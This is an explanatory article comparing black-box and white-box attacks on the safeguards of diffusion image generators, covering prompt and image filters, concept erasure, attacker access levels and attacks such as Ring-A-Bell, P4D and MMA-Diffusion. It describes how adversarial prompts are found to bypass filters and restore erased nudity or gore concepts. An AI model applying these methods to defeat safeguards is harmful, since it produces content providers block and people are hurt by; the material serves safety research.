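# Text-only black-box attacks on diffusion image generators compared with white-box attacks

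## How does a text-to-image system work, and where are its safeguards?

A text-to-image system generates a picture from a written prompt, such as "a photo of a zebra in a field". Most of the systems attacked in published research are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step to leave a picture. The best known is Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released to the public in August 2022. Anyone can download its weights (the numbers the network learned in training), so both attackers and defenders have used it to test their methods. Closed commercial services operate on a far larger scale. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people make 4 billion images a week with the company's products.

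These models can also produce images that their developers want to prevent, including nudity, gore and imitations of living artists. Developers therefore add safeguards, and researchers attack them to test how well they work. Some attackers change only the words of the prompt. Others change how the system samples the image, or use the model's weights to compute which words to send. What each attacker can achieve depends on where the safeguards operate in the process that turns a prompt into an image.

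### From prompt to picture

The design behind Stable Diffusion comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), in which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues set out to reduce the computation that diffusion models need. Earlier diffusion models worked directly on pixels, and training the strongest of them took hundreds of days on a graphics processor. Rombach and colleagues first train an autoencoder, a pair of networks. The encoder $\mathcal{E}$ compresses an image $x$ into a much smaller array of numbers, the latent $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$, and the decoder $\mathcal{D}$ turns a latent back into an image. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64, and the diffusion model works on that grid.

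The denoiser is the network that does this work. In training, it receives the latent of a real image to which the trainers have added a known amount of random noise, together with the image's caption, and it has to predict the noise. Its score is the loss

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{E}(x),\,y,\,\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1),\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_\theta(y)) \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

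Here $\epsilon$ is the noise added during training, with each entry drawn from a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 1. The step number $t$ runs from 1 to $T$, with higher values meaning more noise, and $z_t$ is the latent at step $t$. The text encoder $\tau_\theta$ turns the caption $y$ into the embedding $\tau_\theta(y)$. The denoiser is $\epsilon_\theta$, and $\theta$ is the set of trainable weights. The notation $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2^2$ gives the sum of squared differences between the true and predicted noise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images, captions, noise draws and steps. Rombach and colleagues trained the text encoder and denoiser together. Stable Diffusion instead uses the pretrained text encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors.

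When a user asks for a picture of a zebra, the text encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each. Together these vectors are the embedding, $c$. The system then draws a random starting latent, $z_T$, using a number called the seed. The denoiser uses $z_T$ and $c$ to predict the noise, and the system removes part of that noise to get a slightly cleaner latent, $z_{T-1}$. The system repeats this step, usually dozens of times, until it reaches $z_0$, which the decoder turns into the pixels of the final image.

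Words and image meet inside the denoiser, in its cross-attention layers:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \qquad Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K = W_K\,c,\quad V = W_V\,c$$

In this formula, $\varphi(z_t)$ is the denoiser's representation of the half-finished image, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned matrices, and $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Each position in the image supplies a query (a row of $Q$), and each token supplies a key and a value (rows of $K$ and $V$). The softmax turns the match between a query and each key into weights that add up to one, and the position receives the weighted sum of the values. Where an animal is taking shape, the token "zebra" gets a large weight and its value vector contributes the stripes. One family of safeguards edits $W_K$ and $W_V$.

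One more formula governs sampling. A denoiser trained as above tends to follow the prompt only loosely, and Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, found a cheap way to tighten its hold. During training they replace the caption with an empty one at random, so that one network can predict noise both with and without a prompt. During sampling they run it both ways and exaggerate the difference:

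$$\tilde\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)\big]$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for the empty prompt, $s$ is the guidance scale, and $\tilde\epsilon_\theta$ is the noise estimate that the system uses. (This formula and those below omit the step number $t$, which is still an input.) Suppose that for one number in the latent the denoiser predicts 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it. At $s = 7.5$, a common setting for Stable Diffusion, the system uses 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. At $s = 0$ it would ignore the prompt. Ho and Salimans write the same rule as $(1+w)$ times the prediction with the prompt minus $w$ times the one without, so $s = 1 + w$. A drawback of stronger guidance, according to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), is that it makes the images for a given prompt more alike.

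The prompt enters this process only through the embedding $c$. The seed, the number of steps and $s$ are set separately.

Newer systems depart from this design to varying degrees. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX are still diffusion models, but their denoiser is a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, instead of the convolutional U-Net used in early Stable Diffusion. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes GPT-4o's image generation as autoregressive, a larger change from the older DALL·E, which is a diffusion model. An autoregressive model produces an image piece by piece, with each piece depending on those before it. All these systems still take a prompt and return a finished image, so checks on the prompt and the image carry over fairly easily, but safeguards inside the model have to be rebuilt for each design.

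### Safeguards along the way

The earliest point at which a developer can intervene is the training data. A model trained without images of something should have trouble drawing it. Stability AI tried this with Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it trained from scratch on data with explicit images removed. The training took 150,000 GPU-hours. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) measured the effect with 4,703 prompts that Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) had gathered from real users in *Safe Latent Diffusion*. A nudity detector flagged 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0, a reduction of a little under half.

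A prompt filter checks the prompt after the user submits it. *Mind the Gap* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) lists the usual kinds: lists of forbidden words, classifiers trained on labelled text, and language models that judge the intent of the whole sentence. *SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023) describes another kind, which works on embeddings and rejects any prompt whose vector lies within a set distance of a forbidden one. A word list matches only the words themselves, so a list containing "zebra" blocks a request for a zebra crossing but lets through a description of a striped wild horse.

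Some systems rewrite the prompt and then generate an image from the new version. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) describes ORES, a 2023 method in which a language model replaces restricted terms with related harmless ones before the text reaches the generator. There is some evidence that live services do this too. *A Safety Report* found that Google's Nano Banana Pro softens risky prompts, while ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 either blocks a request or lets it through unsoftened. On the same benchmark, 52% of Nano Banana Pro's results were safe, compared with 40% of Seedream's. A system that rewrites a prompt may return a harmless image without notifying the user of the change.

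At the far end of the path stands the image filter. It can be an ordinary classifier that developers have trained on acceptable and unacceptable pictures. Stable Diffusion 1.4 shipped with a different kind, which Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from its undocumented code. The filter runs the finished image through CLIP's image encoder to get a vector $v$ and compares it with 17 stored vectors $u_1, \dots, u_{17}$, each of which is the CLIP text embedding of a sensitive concept. It discards the image if, for any $i$,

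$$\cos(v, u_i) = \frac{v \cdot u_i}{\lVert v \rVert\,\lVert u_i \rVert} > h_i$$

where $h_i$ is the threshold for that concept. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they have nothing in common. The developers had published the vectors without the words, so Rando and colleagues embedded a long list of candidate words and looked for matches. They recovered 15 of the 17 exactly. All 17 concerned sex and nudity, which explained why the filter let violence and gore pass. It also erred in the other direction. A harmless prompt for Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit triggered it in 8 of 15 attempts, and the same prompt with Joe Biden's name never did.

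Anyone who runs Stable Diffusion at home can delete this filter from the code. Users of a commercial service can't, and the operator can combine several checks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which covers the version before Images 2.6 (November 2026), describes its safeguards in order. Classifiers help to keep harmful material out of the training data. When a request arrives, language models check it against policy before it goes to the image generator. A separate safety model then checks the text and any uploaded picture, and checks the generated image before the user sees it. When OpenAI tested the larger of its two models with prompts designed to produce forbidden images, 77.0% ended in a harmless image, 21.9% were blocked, and 1.09% produced a forbidden image that reached the user. The proportions varied widely by subject. For political content, 90.4% of the prompts ended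 in a harmless image, but for sexual content only 10.4% did and another 89.1% were blocked. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, so the 1.09% does not estimate the rate in ordinary traffic.

### Concept erasure

Filters don't change what the generator can draw, whereas concept erasure tries to make it unable to draw a chosen concept, either by editing the model or by steering its sampling. Kim and Qi sort the erasure methods into fine-tuning, closed-form editing, and intervention during sampling.

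Fine-tuning means further training. The standard example is ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), the method of Gandikota and colleagues. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model, with weights $\theta^*$, and trains a second copy, with weights $\theta$, until its predictions match

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) \;\leftarrow\; \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, \varnothing) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, \varnothing)\big]$$

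where $c$ is now the embedding of the concept to erase and $\eta$ sets the strength. This is the guidance formula with a negative scale. Guidance pushes the image towards the prompt, and ESD teaches the model to move away from it whenever the prompt is "zebra". The training takes 1,000 steps and needs no new pictures, since the model supplies its own. A variant called ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, and its effect depends on the concept's name appearing in the prompt. ESD-u changes the other layers and works more broadly, sometimes too broadly: when Gandikota and colleagues used it to erase Van Gogh, other painters' styles suffered as well. They also wrote that even users with access to the weights could not circumvent the erasure, a claim that attacks published by 2024 refuted.

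Closed-form editing replaces the training with a single calculation. In UCE, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, look for a new matrix $W$ to put in place of the old $W_K$ or $W_V$, here written $W^{\text{old}}$:

$$\min_W \sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - W^{\text{old}} c_i^* \rVert_2^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j \rVert_2^2$$

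$E$ is the set of concepts to erase, $c_i^*$ is the embedding of the concept that should take the place of $c_i$, and $P$ is the set of concepts to preserve. With "zebra" in $E$ and "horse" as its replacement, the first sum asks the matrix to answer "zebra" as it used to answer "horse". The second asks it to treat everything in $P$ as before. This is a least-squares problem, and its exact solution is

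$$W = \Big(\sum_{c_i \in E} W^{\text{old}} c_i^* c_i^\top + \sum_{c_j \in P} W^{\text{old}} c_j c_j^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{c_i \in E} c_i c_i^\top + \sum_{c_j \in P} c_j c_j^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

which a computer finds in under a minute. There is a limit to how much one matrix can absorb. After the erasure of 100 artists' styles the model's FID, a measure of image quality where lower is better, had moved only from 14.49 to 15.09. After 500 it stood at 72.40. Work on this family continues, and *Empty SPACE* (2026) builds on UCE with an iterative version that produces a sparse matrix. Note what UCE leaves alone. The text encoder and the rest of the denoiser keep their old weights, including whatever they use to paint stripes, and this is probably one reason why attackers have been able to bring erased concepts back.

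Steering during sampling changes no weights at all. Safe Latent Diffusion, the method of Schramowski and colleagues, adds a term to the guidance formula:

$$\bar\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_p, c_S) = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing) - \gamma\big], \qquad \gamma = \mu\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_S) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)\big]$$

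Here $c_p$ is the embedding of the user's prompt, and $c_S$ is the embedding of a text that names what the operator does not want. Subtracting $\gamma$ pushes the image away from that text. The factor $\mu$ is set separately for each number in the latent and is zero wherever the prompt is not leading towards the unwanted concept, so a picture of a barn should come out almost unchanged. The method can also start subtracting only after the first few steps, to keep the overall composition.

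*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) calls a concept-removal method internal if it changes the model and external if it works from outside, as Safe Latent Diffusion does. Anyone with the weights and the code can switch off an external method. The paper also notes that most tests of fine-tuning methods used U-Net models, which provides little evidence about SD3.5 or FLUX. Its own method targets a narrow layer that all these newer models have between the text encoder and the generator. It replaces this layer with a substitute that allows single concepts to be disabled. The paper describes the change as persistent even for someone with full access. That seems too strong where the original model is public, because such a person could put the old layer back.

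### What counts as a successful attack

Li and colleagues write the whole guarded system as one function of the prompt $x$:

$$\mathcal{T}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{blocked}, & \mathcal{F}(x) = 1 \\ \text{blocked}, & \mathcal{F}(x) = 0 \text{ and } \mathcal{H}(\mathcal{G}(x)) = 1 \\ \mathcal{G}(x), & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the prompt filter and $\mathcal{H}$ the image filter, each returning 1 when it flags its input, and let $\mathcal{G}$ be the generator, including any rewriting or erasure. An attacker who wants the image that prompt $x$ describes must find another prompt $x'$ such that $\mathcal{F}(x') = 0$, $\mathcal{H}(\mathcal{G}(x')) = 0$, and $\mathcal{G}(x')$ still shows what $x$ describes. Such an $x'$ is an adversarial prompt. Yang and colleagues define the term in nearly the same way and stress that a prompt is adversarial only in relation to another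 prompt that the system blocks.

It is easy to meet some of the conditions and miss the rest. If zebras are forbidden, "a photo of a dog" passes both filters and is worthless to the attacker. Published attacks fail like this quite often. In the tests of Li and colleagues, an older attack named DACA got 59.33% of its prompts past ShieldGemma, a prompt filter built on a language model, but only 13.33% led Stable Diffusion 1.5 to an image that a detector judged unsafe, even with four images per prompt. The share of prompts that get through is the bypass rate. The number that matters more is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that yield the forbidden content. For $N$ prompts with $k$ images each,

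$$\text{ASR-}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\mathcal{F}(x_i') = 0 \ \text{ and } \ J = 1 \text{ for at least one of the } k \text{ images}\,\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not, and $J$ is a classifier that acts as judge. ASR-1 allows one image per prompt. ASR-4 allows four and counts the prompt as a success if any of them qualifies. In tests of concept erasure there is often no prompt filter, and the condition on $\mathcal{F}$ drops out.

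Researchers usually use an ordinary image classifier to check whether an image shows a given object. To test the erasure of objects such as French horns, the UCE team generated 500 images per class and checked whether the classifier's top label was still the erased object. For unsafe content, researchers use a detector that gives a yes-or-no answer, and the choice of detector can change the result considerably. In tests by Li and colleagues, one attack on one system had an ASR-4 of 18.67% when measured with the detector MHSC and 32.67% with another, Q16. Success rates from papers that use different classifiers or detectors are therefore hard to compare.

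The judge must also be a different classifier from the system's own image filter. If $J$ and $\mathcal{H}$ were the same, every image that reached the user would count as safe and the ASR would be zero by definition. In a system with an image filter, the ASR measures how often an image passes the filter but the judge labels it unsafe. Many experiments avoid the problem by having no image filter. The six local systems of Li and colleagues each consist of a prompt filter and a generator, so the success rates against them are for a weaker defence than the function above.

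ASR-4 is naturally higher than ASR-1, though by less than one might expect. Against a small text classifier and Stable Diffusion 1.5, Li and colleagues' attack got 75.33% of its prompts past the classifier and had an ASR-1 of 42.67% under MHSC. If all the prompts that got past the classifier were equally likely to succeed with each new seed, generating four images would raise the success rate to about 73%, but the measured ASR-4 was 50.00%. In that test, at least, success depended much more on the prompt than on the random starting noise.

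## What can each kind of attacker see and change?

A customer of a commercial image service and a hobbyist with Stable Diffusion's weights on a home computer can attack the same kind of safeguard, but from very different positions. Kim and Qi give a formula for attacks on concept erasure that helps to tell these positions apart. With $x'$ for the prompt that the attacker sends, $z_T$ for the starting latent and $\mathcal{G}$ for the protected generator, the attacker's task is

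$$\min_{x',\,z_T} \lVert \mathcal{G}(x', z_T) - I \rVert$$

where $I$ is an image that shows the erased concept, say a zebra. Most customers choose $x'$ and nothing else. Some can also influence the starting latent or other sampling settings. Anyone with the weights can calculate how the picture would respond to a small change in either input. And anyone who runs the code can put a different generator in place of $\mathcal{G}$, at which point there is no problem left to solve.

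### Levels of access

| Access | What the attacker sees | What the attacker may change | What it costs | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, no queries | Nothing before the one real attempt | The prompt | One request, perhaps a language model to write it | Any customer |
| Text and queries | An image or a refusal after each attempt | The prompt, repeatedly | Fees, time, the risk that the provider notices | Any customer |
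| Text and a surrogate encoder | Embeddings from a public text encoder | The prompt | Computing time on the attacker's own machine | Any customer who can run a model such as CLIP |
| Control of sampling | Finished images, and intermediate latents for those who run the sampler | Several weighted prompts, seed, guidance, step count, sometimes the starting latent itself | Extra passes through the denoiser | Customers of services with these settings, anyone with open weights |
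| Weights and gradients | Every number inside the model | All of the above, plus the embedding | A graphics processor, often with two models in memory | Anyone who downloads open weights, the developer's own testers |
| Freedom to alter the system | Everything | Filters, weights and code | Almost nothing to delete a filter, some training to restore a concept | Anyone who runs the system themselves |

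An attacker who has the weights can do everything that attackers with less access can, but the lower levels of access don't include one another. For example, a customer who can set the seed may not know which text encoder the service uses, and an attacker with a surrogate encoder may or may not also query the service.

At the lowest level, the attacker in *CollageAttack* (2026) fills in a fixed template, sends a single request and doesn't use the result to improve the prompt. An attacker who tries again learns a little each time. *Unified Prompt Attack Against Text-to-Image Generation Models* (Peng, Ke and colleagues, 2025) reduces the feedback to two cases, "Pass" if an image comes back and "Deny" if none does. "Deny" doesn't show whether the prompt filter or the image filter blocked the request. A service that silently rewrites prompts may reveal even less. Peng and colleagues also point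 out that providers can easily spot a long run of queries. They therefore train their attack on models they run themselves and adapt it to the online service with only a few requests.

Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models*, call their attack query-free because a trained language model rewrites each new prompt without consulting the target. For two of the three variants, however, training that language model did require queries. They had the model rewrite each of 66,000 unsafe prompts twice, then ran the results through the protected generator to see which version did better, which took about 132,000 requests. On an open model this only takes computing time, but a commercial provider would have charged for the requests and had many chances to notice them.

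With a surrogate encoder, an attacker can search for prompts without querying the service. Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023) stress in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable Are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* that their attack uses only a text encoder and runs offline, so an attacker can prepare the prompts in advance. The provider sees no sign of the attack until the attacker submits one of them.

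Several companies have sold customers control over sampling. According to Midjourney's *Multi-Prompts & Weights*, customers can divide a prompt into parts that the system processes separately and then combines into one image. The interface in NVIDIA's *stable diffusion xl* accepts several prompts with positive or negative weights, along with a guidance scale, a sampler, a seed and a number of steps. AWS's *Stability.ai Diffusion 1.0 text to image* lists much the same settings for customers of Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service. Providers can also withdraw such controls. The 2026 guide *AI Image Generation* reports that Midjourney's V8 versions no longer support multi-prompts but still support seeds, although repeating a seed now gives a 99% identical image instead of an exact copy.

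A seed also gives only limited control. It selects one of the starting latents that the system's random-number generator can produce, whereas someone who runs the sampler can set every number in $z_T$. The extra computing is modest either way. Petsiuk and Saenko (2024), in *Concept Arithmetics for Circumventing Concept Inhibition in Diffusion Models*, combine several prompts in one image to bring back an erased concept, which adds only one denoiser pass per step for each extra prompt. Ordinary guided sampling already takes two passes per step, so two extra prompts double the work.

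An attacker with the weights can do much more, but needs more than the protected model alone. Hsu and colleagues derive a white-box version of their own attack that also requires an unprotected model, similar enough in design for the two models' noise predictions to be comparable. The calculation may also need many samples to give an accurate estimate. P4D, another attack from 2023, has the same requirements. A real attacker would have little reason to use these attacks, because someone with an unprotected model can already use it to generate the removed concept. They make more sense as tests of whether the protected model has lost the concept.

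The same applies even more to people who can alter the system, because they can remove its filters and often download the original weights again. In most experiments on erasure, the convention is that the attacker may read the weights but not change them. Some defences do address attackers who can change the weights. Kim and Qi describe IMMA, a 2023 method that changes a model's weights in advance to make it harder for others to fine-tune a concept back in.

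### Why papers disagree about "black-box"

*Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (Truong, Dang and Le, 2024) classifies attackers on image generators by their access, using standard terms from computer security. It defines a black-box attacker as one who sees only finished images. A gray-box attacker can also extract the denoiser's output at each step, but not the weights. A white-box attacker has the weights, the code and everything else. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) uses nearly identical definitions.

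Other surveys define the levels of access differently. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) defines a gray-box attacker as anyone with partial knowledge of the target, which is common when a company builds a closed product around open components. An attacker who knows that a closed service uses CLIP would be gray-box under this definition but not under Truong and colleagues'. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) adds a fourth class, "generation-flow", and records the number of queries separately, which is sensible because that number can vary widely within one level of access.

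Papers disagree most about how to classify two attacks from 2023, Ring-A-Bell and the text attack in *MMA-Diffusion* by Yang, Gao and colleagues (2023). Both search for a prompt whose embedding in a public text encoder is close to a chosen target embedding, and neither uses the denoiser. Hsu and colleagues describe Ring-A-Bell as needing only black-box access. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, class both attacks as white-box. The benchmark *JailbreakDiffBench* does too, because the attacks need the text encoder's weights. Jiang and colleagues call both "no-box", the class with the least access, because the attacker never queries the target model, and they reserve "black-box" for attackers who do.

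MMA-Diffusion can be confusing to classify because it contains two attacks, one on text and one on images. The image attack makes tiny changes to an uploaded picture so that the edited result gets past Stable Diffusion's image filter. This attack is plainly white-box, since it uses the filter's stored vectors and thresholds, and *Mirage* (2026) notes that it assumes access to the filter's internal information. *PLA Prompt Learning Attack against Text to Image Generative Models* (Lyu, 2025) applies the "white-box" label to MMA-Diffusion as a whole, including the text attack, which needs much less access.

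Dang, Hu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffZOO* that an attack built on CLIP is not strictly black-box, since CLIP is part of the diffusion model under attack. They add that if the target uses a different text encoder, the method becomes a transfer attack, developed on one model and tried on another. Their own method only sends prompts to the target and examines the images.

An attacker with a copy of CLIP knows exactly what embedding the denoiser in early Stable Diffusion will receive, because the target's text encoder is the same network. But what the attacker knows depends on the target as well as the method. Kim and Qi describe a defence called AdvUnlearn, which retrains the text encoder to resist adversarial prompts. An ordinary copy of CLIP only approximates the retrained encoder. If the target is a closed service, the attacker may not know how good the approximation is.

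Kim and Qi avoid the argument about CLIP by classifying attacks by whether they need access to the diffusion model itself. P4D does, while MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell do not. This division is useful for judging whether an attack depends on the sampling process, but it fits Petsiuk and Saenko's method poorly. Kim and Qi place that method among the attacks that need access to the diffusion model, and describe such access as rare in practice. Petsiuk and Saenko say they need no weights, only an interface that combines prompts, which they call a weaker requirement than full access.

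Access to the weights is not especially rare, because anyone can download open models such as Stable Diffusion. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Stable Diffusion had produced over 12 billion images, or 80% of the AI images on the Internet. Users of OpenAI's image products now make that many in three weeks, so the share from open models has probably fallen considerably.

### Finding an attack and delivering it

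The access an attacker needs to find an attack can be very different from the access needed to carry it out, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing the two.

| Attack | Needed to find it | Needed to carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| *CollageAttack* | A fixed template | A text box |
| DiffZOO | Many queries to the target | A text box |
| Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion (text) | A public text encoder | A text box |
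| P4D | Weights of a protected and an unprotected model | A text box |
| MMA-Diffusion (image) | Weights of the generator and the image filter | A service that accepts uploaded pictures |
| Petsiuk and Saenko | A few prompts written by hand | An interface that combines weighted prompts |
| *Circumventing Concept Erasure* | Weights of the protected model | A way to insert an embedding directly |

P4D needs a great deal of access to find a prompt, but the prompt is ordinary text that anyone can type into a closed service. Petsiuk and Saenko's method requires no search, but it doesn't work in an ordinary text box because a customer can't tell the system to subtract one prompt's guidance from another's. *Circumventing Concept Erasure*, an attack that Kim and Qi describe, needs a great deal of access both to find its input and to use it. It computes an embedding that may not correspond to any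 sequence of words, so in practice the attacker has to run the model.

This also explains why MMA-Diffusion has conflicting labels. Yang and colleagues describe a white-box setting, in which the attacker has an open model such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, and a black-box setting, in which the attacker transfers the attack to an online service such as Midjourney. Surveys can therefore classify the attack as white-box based on how the prompts were found, or as black-box based on the service being attacked.

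Mixing up the two questions can affect experiments too. Hsu and colleagues left P4D out of their comparison because, they wrote, it cannot be applied to online services. P4D cannot search for prompts against Midjourney directly, since Midjourney does not publish its weights. But Hsu and colleagues tested online services with prompts they had generated to test concept-removal models, and they could have submitted P4D's prompts in the same way. Those prompts might still have failed, because a prompt that exploits one model's particular weights will only work on another model that shares the weakness.

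The best classification for a comparison that depends on the sampling process is close to Kim and Qi's, but with multi-prompt attacks in a separate class. Here, a text-only black-box attack changes only the prompt and uses nothing from inside the target system. A public text encoder on the attacker's machine counts as a surrogate, even if the target uses the same one. A sampling-level attack needs some control over how the target generates the image, whether or not the attacker has the weights. A white-box attack uses the target's weights, internal outputs or gradients, apart from those of such a public encoder.

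These labels describe an attack on a particular target. P4D is white-box against the open model whose weights it uses, but typing the resulting prompt into Midjourney is a text-only black-box attack with the open model as its surrogate. The objection from Dang and colleagues still matters when interpreting results. A success rate against early Stable Diffusion, where attacker and target share a text encoder, is a poor guide to how well the same method would work against a service whose encoder is unknown to outsiders.

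## Why can an attack on the text leave the sampling process alone?

Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion's text attack never run a denoiser, even though the denoiser generates the image the attacker wants. They don't need to, because the prompt influences the image only through its embedding.

### From matching embeddings to matching images

Kim and Qi write the whole of Stable Diffusion as a single formula, here with $\mathcal{S}$ for the sampling process and all its settings:

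$$\text{image} = \mathcal{D}\big(\mathcal{S}(z_T, \tau(x))\big)$$

The prompt $x$ appears only once, inside the text encoder $\tau$.

Two prompts with exactly the same embedding give the same image from the same seed, and the same distribution of images over many seeds. This holds for any sampler, number of steps or guidance scale, because those settings don't depend on the prompt. It also holds under Safe Latent Diffusion, which changes the guidance formula but still receives the prompt as an embedding. Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023) based an early attack on this fact in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*.

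Two different prompts rarely have identical embeddings, so the attacker has to rely on a weaker claim, that similar embeddings give similar images. Let $h(c)$ be the probability that an image made from embedding $c$ shows a zebra, taken over all random draws. The claim is then that

$$|h(c) - h(c')| \le L\,\lVert c - c' \rVert$$

for some constant $L$ that is not too large. If $L$ is small, a prompt whose embedding lies close to that of "a zebra in a field" will produce zebras almost as often. If $L$ is huge, the inequality is true but useless.

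Only experiments can show how smooth the model is. In *CAHS-Attack*, Xia, Dai and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence from attacks that push embeddings away from the original prompt. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and harmless prompts of the form "A photo of" followed by an object. For each attack, they measured the cosine similarity between the original and altered embeddings, and the CLIP score, which measures how well an image fits its caption. Unaltered prompts had a CLIP score of 0.279. One attack lowered the cosine to 0.600 but the score only to 0.257. Their own attack lowered the cosine to 0.185 and the score to 0.149. With longer prompts, a cosine of about 0.8 left the score roughly unchanged.

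This is broadly what a smooth model would do, but a larger change to the embedding does not always damage the images more. Another attack on the short prompts moved the embedding further than the first, to 0.522, but damaged the images less, with a score of 0.269. The direction of the change evidently matters as well as its size.

Defenders can use the same property of the pipeline. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, prove a bound on how often two groups of prompts can differ in what they produce. Let $P^+$ be a group of prompts about zebras and $P^-$ a group about other things. Then

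$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P^+}[h(\tau(x))] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P^-}[h(\tau(x))] + \Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest gap that any classifier in a suitable set can find between the share of $P^+$ embeddings it flags and the share of $P^-$ embeddings it flags. If the best classifier flags 90% of the zebra prompts and 20% of the others, $\Delta$ is 0.7, and the zebra prompts can produce zebras at most 70 percentage points more often.

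To prove the bound, we use the fact that $h$ lies between 0 and 1, so its average equals $\int_0^1 \Pr[h > t]\,dt$. For each $t$, the rule "flag the embedding if $h > t$" is a classifier that the set must include, so the two groups' probabilities of being flagged differ by at most $\Delta$. Integrating over $t$ gives the bound. The bound doesn't assume that the model is smooth, but it applies only to averages over groups. It gives no useful limit for two single prompts with different embeddings, because some classifier can always separate two distinct points. A defender who makes $\Delta$ small has dealt with prompts like those in $P^+$, but not necessarily with a strange string of tokens chosen by an attacker.

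### What the shortcut saves

An attacker could also search for a prompt by looking at the images. Each guided step takes two denoiser passes, so an image made in 50 steps takes about 100. A computer has to carry the gradient back through all of these passes and the decoder to calculate how a change in the prompt would alter the finished image. *JANUS* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the computation as prohibitive when it includes the full pipeline and its filters. The calculation would also require the target's weights. White-box attacks such as P4D avoid most of this computation by comparing noise predictions at a single step.

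Matching embeddings takes one text-encoder pass per candidate prompt. In QF-Attack, Zhuang and colleagues score 20 candidates in each of 50 rounds, or 1,000 in all. They contrast this with an earlier attack that sent 10,000 queries to the image generator for each adversarial prompt. At 50 guided steps per image and two denoiser passes per step, those queries would take a million denoiser passes.

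The difference is even larger for Ring-A-Bell. Its search keeps 200 candidates and runs for 3,000 rounds, which takes about 600,000 encoder passes for one prompt. Generating an image for every candidate would take 60 million denoiser passes. However, the search measures only the distance between embeddings, so the attacker doesn't learn whether the prompt works until they submit it.

### Ring-A-Bell

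Matching the embedding of a blocked prompt is enough to get past a list of forbidden words, but it doesn't defeat concept erasure. If zebras have been erased from a model, a prompt with the same embedding as "a zebra in a field" produces the same zebra-free picture as the original words. Hsu and colleagues therefore target a different embedding, because they suspected that erasure mostly breaks the link between a concept and its usual wording, and that other embeddings could still lead to the concept.

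They begin with $N$ pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept. For each pair they subtract one embedding from the other, and they average the results to get a concept vector:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\tau(x_i^{+}) - \tau(x_i^{-})\big]$$

Here $x_i^{+}$ contains the concept and $x_i^{-}$ does not. Averaging over many pairs is meant to cancel whatever belongs to a particular scene. They then add the vector to the embedding of a starting prompt $x$, with a strength coefficient $\beta$, and look for a string of $K$ real tokens whose embedding comes as close as possible to the result:

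$$\tilde{c} = \tau(x) + \beta\,\hat{c}, \qquad \min_{x'}\ \lVert \tau(x') - \tilde{c} \rVert^2$$

The last step is necessary because an ordinary text box accepts words, not vectors. Hsu and colleagues use a genetic algorithm that starts with random token strings, keeps those closest to the target, and makes new ones by combining them and changing tokens at random.

A toy version with two numbers per embedding shows the arithmetic. Let the first number stand for stripes and the second for open space.

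| Prompt | Embedding |
|---|---|
| a zebra in a field | (0.9, 0.9) |
| a horse in a field | (0.1, 0.8) |
| a zebra in a barn | (0.8, 0.1) |
| a horse in a barn | (0.2, 0.2) |

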